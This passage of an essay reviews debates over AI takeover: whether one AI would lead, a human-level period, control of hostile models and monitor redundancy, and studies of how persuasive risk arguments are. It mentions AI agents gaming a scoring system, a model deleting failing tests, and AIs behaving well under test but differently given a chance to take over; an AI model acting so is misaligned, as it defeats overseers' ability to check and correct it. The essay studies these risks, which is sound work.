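The story also gives Sable no rival of the same ability. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* points out that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each more or less alone in their class on release, and that a small difference in ability can have a large effect. It compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 130 after a hundred generations if each produces 0.98 new ones, but grow to about 7,200 if each produces 1.02. If one AI is far ahead of the others, the argument for takeover doesn't need Karnofsky's assumption that systems from rival companies cooperate. It does need that lead, and the chain reaction comparison helps only if takeover depends on a threshold that one developer crosses well before the others.

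If no AI has a large lead over the others, it matters whether AIs would cooperate. A reader of *The Problem* argued that markets, bureaucracies and religions already rule us, that a world of advanced AI would also contain a great many competing systems, and that firms in that world might behave better than the agents inside them. Someone else replied that this argument deserves more respect than it usually gets on LessWrong, but that the many agents might be copies of a few hostile models. Two copies of an AI that wants only paperclips have no reason to fight over which of them makes the paperclips, whereas a firm's human employees care who gets paid. This is a better reason to expect cooperation than any Karnofsky gives, but it applies only to copies of a model whose goal doesn't refer to itself. Copies that each wanted a high score for themselves would be rivals.

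### The missing years of human-level AI

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research share most of MIRI's fears but have sharply criticized its approach. They study how companies can use AI systems safely even if those systems are hostile. In August 2025, they complained in the comments on MIRI's essay *The Problem* that it had left out a stage in which AI is roughly as capable as people.

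Greenblatt first objected to the essay's claim that as soon as an AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. He listed counterexamples, including chess, mathematics, and writing essays and code. A defender of the essay agreed that the claim was hyperbolic and gave some rough dates.

| Task | When AI could first do it reasonably well | When AI became vastly better than people | Gap |
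|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Mid-1960s | About 2005 | About 40 years |
| Go | 2009 | 2017 | 8 years |
| Recognising a dog in a photograph | 2012 | 2017 | 5 years |

The figure for Go is consistent with the essay's claim that AI passed all the professionals within a year, because the essay counts from the weakest professional and the table counts from a competent amateur program. The right starting point depends on the purpose. An AI that can do a job at all is already useful to defenders, so Greenblatt's count is the better guide to how long people would have to prepare. The defender replied that a machine can transform a task as soon as it is good enough, since it works faster and more cheaply than a person and never gets tired.

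The defender then proposed a softer sentence, which said that within a handful of years of AI matching professionals at a task, people usually can't compete. Shlegeris replied that this would substantially complicate the argument for takeover. If AI is about as good as people at software engineering, research and other remote work for several years before superintelligence arrives, almost everyone will know by then that AI is a very big deal. Researchers can also use these systems to work on alignment, study how and when hostility appears, and monitor more capable successors that they don't trust.

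Asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion, one of the two critics said it made takeover look about a third as likely. Shlegeris put the overall chance of takeover at about 35 percent, which he described as not that different from MIRI's position. Greenblatt expected a window of more than six months to a year in which AI could greatly help with safety work. He guessed there was a 60 percent chance that AI wouldn't scheme against people until some time after it outperformed the top human experts at nearly everything. After also accounting for whether there would be enough time to hand alignment research over to such systems, he estimated about a 35 percent chance of a good outcome by this route. He saw other routes to safety as well.

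Shlegeris also objected to the omission on grounds of honesty. In his analogy, someone who fears an invasion of the United States but doesn't know which coast the enemy will choose shouldn't tell people the attack will come in the east, even if they think the country needs a bigger army either way. A MIRI contributor who had worked on the essay answered that it wasn't clear the western invasion would be any milder, and that the intended readers didn't know any geography. Shlegeris thought ordinary readers could easily tell a few years of obviously human-level AI from a superintelligence that appears suddenly.

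The contributor had a practical point, since a short introduction can't cover every variation that interests specialists. But many thoughtful readers have doubts about the omitted stage, as Shlegeris said, so a writer who thinks it makes no difference should at least explain why. Shlegeris made a related complaint in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares often add a condition to their title's claim, that the superintelligence is built with techniques like today's, but they also frequently state or imply the claim without it. He was sympathetic to the version with the condition. His complaint comes closer to a charge of motte-and-bailey than anything in the criticism of Karnofsky, though Yudkowsky and Soares state both versions openly in the same book.

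Shlegeris thinks accounts of AI risk should include human-level AI, but he doesn't support the weak-assumption argument. He thinks human-level systems would probably pose some risk and that people can probably control them, which he doesn't expect of a superintelligence. In the terms used earlier, he puts p(h), the chance that human-level AIs would succeed if they tried, fairly low as long as developers take precautions. Karnofsky reaches his more alarming answer by supposing that the AIs people use for defence have joined the takeover attempt. MIRI has no reason to dispute Karnofsky's conclusion, but it thinks the stage he describes will hardly matter.

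### Yudkowsky's dragons

Yudkowsky joined the discussion to argue that a slow transition would not help much. He compared the situation to a city raising a dragon. Its keepers can gain experience while it is a harmless baby, but one day it will be strong enough to burn the city, and their methods will have to work the first time. This is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred with different owners. The hundred dragons resemble Karnofsky's scenario, in which many AI systems become dangerous together. The critical point for Yudkowsky is when the systems could win, and they might reach it without any of them being superintelligent.

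Another commenter wrote that carmakers can trust crash tests because the cars they test are nearly the same as the cars on the road. The commenter contrasted this with a hypothetical satellite that runs one set of software in tests and another in flight, with a law against running the flight software on the ground. An AI that knows whether it has a real chance to take over resembles the satellite, because it could behave well in every test and differently when the chance came.

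Shlegeris accepted that nobody can remove this risk, but thought Yudkowsky had shown only that a method might fail in the new conditions, not that it probably would. He argued that everything depends on the gap between the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people and the level at which a plot would succeed.

| When AIs start plotting | What people have to work with |
|---|---|
| Long before they could win | Hostile but weak systems, which researchers can catch, study and try to correct |
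| At about the time they could win | Very little, as with Yudkowsky's dragon |
| Long after they could win | Very capable systems that aren't plotting, and can help to make their successors safe |

He saw no strong reason to expect the middle row. Individual people are clever enough to plot against others, and sometimes do, but are generally not clever enough to overpower humanity.

The weak-assumption argument bears on this table, although nobody in the exchange brought it up. If Karnofsky is right that large numbers of human-level AIs could win, AIs need less capability to succeed than most people assume. That leaves less room for the top row, because the harmless plotters would have to be weaker still, and more room for the bottom row. So the argument undermines one of Shlegeris's grounds for hope and strengthens the other.

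The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the top row best. The agents were far too weak to take over anything, and investigators could afterwards read what they had done. But the agents were plotting against a scoring system, so the incident doesn't show that the more serious kind of plotting will also appear early. An early warning also doesn't help unless people act on it. Yudkowsky complained in 2025 that Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, and that no worldwide halt had followed.

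He also gave a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the period when failures are harmless and the period when they are fatal. Developers see early signs of twelve and deliberately recreate six more in advance, which leaves six that nobody anticipated. A third of the developers' solutions fail under those six changes, and the failures are fatal.

A commenter objected that good safety measures back each other up, so a two-thirds chance of each one holding should be plenty. That depends on whether safety needs all of the measures or only one. With five measures that each have an independent two-thirds chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is (2/3)⁵, or about 13 percent. The chance that at least one holds is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or more than 99 percent. Monitors that can each stop an AI are of the second kind, though the 99 percent figure doesn't apply if they share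 a blind spot, since they would then tend to fail together. Measures that give an AI the right aims may be of the first kind, since one badly wrong aim could make an AI dangerous however good the others are.

### What each side would do

Bensinger and colleagues want governments to stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. They expect this consensus to take a long time, possibly several generations of researchers. As a first step, they ask governments to set up an "off switch" by identifying the relevant companies, tracking the hardware, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance on who can order a shutdown. They hope this will attract wider support than a full ban because it would also help in smaller emergencies, such as a flood of automated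 misinformation during an epidemic.

An off switch seems to have wider support than a long halt. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly endorses the off switch but considers a long halt expensive and risky, and looks mainly to strategies that don't need one. The blogger also doubts that AI will move quickly from human level to superintelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had criticised the book, wrote in the comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that having the option to slow AI development in the future would be extremely valuable. An off switch also suits the argument that doesn't assume superintelligence. Karnofsky's scenario becomes irreversible once the AIs have property that outsiders are afraid to attack, and a government that already knows where the large computers are has a better chance of acting before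 then.

Shlegeris would put more effort into the years when AI is near human level. Developers would assume that their systems might be hostile, restrict and monitor them, investigate any plotting they found, and put the systems to work on safety. In Greenblatt's hopeful scenarios, people similarly hand alignment research to AIs that are good enough to do it and aren't yet scheming. Another participant described Shlegeris's approach as getting ten people into each company, and contrasted this way of working with limited resources with MIRI's attempt to change what politicians could openly discuss. Asked what he would tell the public, Shlegeris said he would do something like the AI Futures Project's work, which resembles MIRI's but uses arguments he thinks are correct and recommends different policies.

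The MIRI contributor doubted that anyone could predict the near-human period well enough to build a strategy on it. The various ways it might save us all looked unlikely, and their failures looked correlated, so adding up their chances would overstate our overall odds. Yudkowsky allowed that if the optimists were right that a couple of extra years of testing would solve alignment, and wrong only in thinking that companies would take those years unprompted, then society could perhaps secure the time with something less drastic than shutting down all work on superintelligence. He didn't believe that two years would be enough.

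## Whether the modest version persuades

Bensinger and Shlegeris want different things from governments and AI companies, but both have to convince doubters, as does anyone arguing from human-level AI. leplen thought that talk of nanobots drove doubters away, and Ricón expected a case without them to be more compelling. Researchers can test these claims by giving people different versions of the argument and asking what they believe afterwards. They have tested several arguments for AI risk in roughly this way, but mostly without varying the premises that matter here.

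### The reasons people give

Some people say that nanotechnology put them off. Torres said so in public, and a participant in one online discussion reported seeing several sceptics on social media cite Yudkowsky's claims about it as a key reason for rejecting the whole argument. Ricón's essay on Nintil quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who said in 2019 that many AI researchers, perhaps most, "bounce off" a shortened version of the case. Garfinkel himself worried, as he said some technical researchers did, that the scenarios often involve a massive jump in a single system's ability and are hard to match to anything recognisable.

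Such reports are weak evidence. People who write posts about why they reject an argument aren't typical readers, and someone who found the nanobots gripping has no reason to complain about them. People may also give a reason other than the one that moved them. Somebody who finds the whole subject silly will naturally point to its silliest-sounding part, and might point to another part if that one were missing. Steven Pinker, whom Ricón also quotes, thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless, so dropping nanotechnology wouldn't answer his objection.

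Scott Alexander doubts that people's stated reasons explain much of their skepticism about AI risk. In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Astral Codex Ten, he guesses that people decide the claim must be false because it isn't obviously true and accepting it would mean changing everything, which would be inconvenient. They then use whatever argument comes to mind first. He admits to treating warnings about falling sperm counts the same way. If he is right, the modest version has little advantage, because a reader who accepts it faces the same inconvenience.

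Alexander also observes that the moderates and MIRI each sincerely believe their own message and, "coincidentally", think it is better publicity. Moderates expect a cautious tone to keep academics, companies and governments listening. MIRI thinks the public is tired of messages that sound focus-grouped and might respond to a blunt one. This coincidence is a reason to distrust both camps' judgment about what persuades, but they are mostly predicting how different audiences will react, so both could be right.

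He prefers a sober story like *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that he worked on, and complains that every dramatic twist in the tale of Sable gives readers another chance to say it sounds crazy. *AI 2027* also ends in superintelligence, so he is praising how the story is told, which a writer can change without weakening any premise.

### Ten arguments tried on the public

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of Americans by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

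In the main round, 65 percent of people didn't change their estimate, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percent (presumably percentage points) from an already high starting point, with a mean of 24 percent and a median of 11. The pollsters also included a dummy text, which they introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts even though it did little to raise estimates, so how compelling readers find an argument is evidently a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds.

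AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the wording of the ten real arguments, so readers can compare each argument's premises with how persuasive it was.

| Effect on estimates | Argument | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised them most | Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic |
| | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention and spread of dangerous technologies |
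| | Speed | Events move too fast for people to control |
| Came next | Second species | AI has abilities superior to ours, as ours are to other animals' |
| | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly competent AI pursues goals that conflict with human welfare |
| | Inferiority | AI decides so much better than people that they hand over most decisions |
| Raised them least | Black boxes, large impacts, competition, expert opinion | Various, and mostly vaguer |

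The poll doesn't show whether leaving out superintelligence makes an argument more persuasive. None of the arguments in the top group needs AI to be smarter than people, but none needs a hostile AI either, so either omission could have helped. The argument about catastrophic tools even relies on dangerous inventions that don't exist yet, which leplen would have expected to put readers off. The poll also included no argument based on a huge population of human-level AIs.

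The ranking is also shaky, because two or three people could have reordered it. The 500 people were spread over eleven texts, so each text had about 45 readers, of whom roughly nine raised their estimates and seven lowered them. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis. The poll's question sets timing aside by asking what happens if people develop very advanced AI, but it combines AI's ability to take over with its willingness to try.

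In the first round, the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. An essay as candid about objections as Ricón's may therefore fail to persuade some readers, though a commenter suggested that following each objection with a reply might prevent this.

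The other odd result is that the argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter suggested that it lowered readers' estimates because it quoted experts' estimates of up to about 5 percent, which was less than many readers already believed. The same could happen to a writer who honestly presents the modest argument as giving a floor of less than 1 percent, because readers may mistake the floor for an estimate.

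### Wording and warnings

A larger experiment gives some idea of whether tone matters by itself. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans online and asked their views on AI before and after they read a packet of seven or eight pages about it. Four of the five packets were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Two of these used humanlike language, for example that nobody understands how the models "think", and two used plainer words such as "mechanisms". The researchers had 815 participants after excluding people who failed a reading test.

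Humanlike language made little or no difference, but the fifth packet changed its 97 readers' views substantially. It contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. So a short reading can change people's views, and its argument seems to matter more than whether it describes AI as a person. The experiment doesn't show whether sounding like science fiction matters, since nobody in it read about nanobots.

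The questionnaire separated topics well, with questions about losing control grouped apart from those about job losses, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. One control question asked whether people might be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. This comes close to the capability premise, though a reader might agree because they expect AI to resist being turned off or because they expect companies to depend on it. Everyone in the fifth group read the same warning, so the experiment can't compare modest premises with strong ones.

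### An audience for the strong version

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested the strong version at Harvard. Soares summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience also asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after.

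They gave the probability that future AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | None | +12 |
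| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | None | 20% | −4 |

If bluntness generally repelled newcomers, some of these fifteen should have moved the other way. But they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the audience already put the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke. The people leplen worried about would have stayed at home. The study also had no comparison group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The researchers acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk.

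Their question again combines ability with motive, and nobody heard a talk based on human-level AI. The survey also could not have shown much movement on policy, because 93 percent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed.

Kestin and Soares compare this with other groups. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same sentence. AI researchers surveyed that year gave a median answer of 5 percent to a similar question about extinction or disempowerment that did not assume unimpeded companies. These surveys differ too much for exact comparison, but the public seems fairly ready to worry without hearing an argument. The modest version may be more useful for persuading specialists, as leplen thought when he wrote about physicists.

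### Specialists and forecasters

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) A computer assigned each one at random to read one of four texts:

- an excerpt on the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook
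- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *Wired* news story that mentioned neither existential risk nor AI of general ability

Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect of any text. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could have missed any difference that wasn't large. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible. In the written comments, one reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predicting the future by extending a graph.

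Field's survey separates the parts of the argument better than the others do. Before reading, 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, which roughly denies the capability premise. On motives, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced systems. On timing, 42 percent thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about. Field defined it as AI better at science and engineering than the best human scientists. Some of the 42 percent might expect AI as capable as an ordinary remote worker much sooner, in which case the modest premise would reduce their doubt about timing. The survey can't show whether it would, because the four texts weren't weak and strong versions of the same argument.

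The same paper describes interviews that Vael Gates held with about 100 AI researchers in 2022. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred material by other machine-learning researchers, and preferred technical writing to philosophy. This is useful to anyone choosing an author, but as with the music argument, what people like to read can be very different from what changes their minds.

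Field suspects that sceptics often don't know the literature. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. That could mean that reading persuades people, or that worried people read more.

The best evidence on this comes from a Forecasting Research Institute project, funded by Open Philanthropy and described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate prediction. The participants spent eight weeks reading, holding calls and debating in writing, and the typical sceptic put in 80 hours. The median sceptic's probability of an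 existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, partly because some of them saw that governments had started to take notice.

The two groups largely agreed about AI's future abilities. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88 percent. Karnofsky's argument requires less than this. But the sceptics expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045. The sceptics also thought it would remain very hard to kill everyone. Some said advanced nanotechnology was unlikely to arrive in time, but they also said that killing everyone in remote places, such as a Canadian town that can only be reached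 by air or sea, would be an enormous logistical task.

At least one worried participant, writing as Vincent, made an argument close to the modest one. He wrote that an AI could be worse than people in many ways and still destroy the world if it could copy itself, act on its own and find unknown software flaws slightly better than people do. He then added bioweapons and some self-improvement. The sceptics' median barely moved, although nobody tested Vincent's argument separately from everything else the sceptics read.

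The study treats ability as a separate topic, along with timing, goals and society's response, but its main question was about extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and comfortable wouldn't count, so a sceptic could accept that AI might take control and still answer 0.12 percent. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, made a similar complaint. His views were otherwise close to the worried group's, but he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. The researchers also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The groups' medians on that question were much closer, at 30 percent for the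 sceptics and 40 percent for the worried group.

### What 2026 may have changed

Some assumptions that once sounded incredible no longer do. Alexander recalls that around 2005 people objected that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, and advocates answered with elaborate stories about how it might escape. He thinks the only sensible reply to that objection now is "lol". Human-level ability at a computer has also become easier to imagine. Kestin and Soares mention AI systems able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters expected.

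But progress of that kind may not change sceptics' views much. In the 2023 collaboration, participants said how various events before 2030 would change their estimates of the risk. The figures below show how many of those who answered would become more worried.

| Event | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
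| AI writes AI | 9 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| Progress in lethal technologies | 5 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 3 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Short-term change in economic growth | 2 of 9 | 4 of 8 |

Most sceptics, then, were not waiting for evidence of clever AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to the event in the first row, but it didn't match because the agents stopped when their tests ended.

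The incident ought to help the modest version more than the strong one, because only the modest one needs many AI systems to work together. Field's survey appeared in early 2025, Kestin and Soares questioned their audience in March 2026, and Hou and colleagues finished collecting answers that May, all before the incident, so none of them can show whether it has changed sceptics' minds.

### An experiment that would answer the question

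The researchers should recruit one large group of people, including many AI specialists and declared sceptics, and randomly assign each person to read one of five texts. Two would argue that a vast population of human-level AIs could take over, one in plain language and one as a vivid story. Two would argue the same about a single superintelligence, again one plain and one vivid, with the nanobots in the vivid one. The fifth would be about AI but not about danger. All four arguments would stipulate that the AIs are hostile, and would have the same length and named author. This design separates leplen's two complaints because it separately varies how much the reader has to assume and how much the text sounds like science fiction.

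Afterwards everyone would answer the same questions:

1. If a very large number of human-level AIs tried together to take control for good, how likely would they be to succeed?
2. How likely would a single superintelligence be to succeed?
3. How likely are AI systems ever to try?
4. When, if ever, will AI reach human level?
5. How likely is a takeover overall?
6. Should governments pay for stronger cybersecurity, build an off switch, or halt work on superintelligence everywhere?

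Asking readers only about overall risk could hide that the text had fully persuaded them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2 percent chance that human-level AIs will ever try to take over together, and the modest text raises their estimate of the AIs' chance of winning from 10 percent to 60 percent. The text has persuaded them of everything Karnofsky set out to show, but their estimate of the overall risk from this route has risen only from 0.2 percent to 1.2 percent. Policy needs its own question because people's policy views don't closely follow their probability estimates. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration saw no reason to respond differently to a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying than to a 1 percent chance.

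Sample size is the main expense. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual standard of significance, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n ≈ 16 × (spread of answers ÷ difference to detect)².

If probability estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, a study would need about 400 people per text, or 2,000 in all, to detect a difference of 5 points. To detect a difference of 1.3 points, the average shift in the AI Impacts poll, it would need about 5,900 per text. That poll had 45 readers per text, so it could reliably have detected only differences of about 15 points or more between two arguments, unless comparing each person's answers before and after reduced the noise.

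The researchers should also let people stop reading and record where they stop. leplen feared that a physicist would close the page at the word "nanobots", and an experiment that pays people to finish, or drops those who don't, would miss that reaction. A few weeks later, everyone could read the other version and answer the policy questions again. That would test the warning from 2013 that people recruited with a mild story may resist the measures a harsher one calls for. A modest text that kept doubters reading but left them opposed to any halt would satisfy Ricón, who mainly wants better defences, but be of little use to MIRI.
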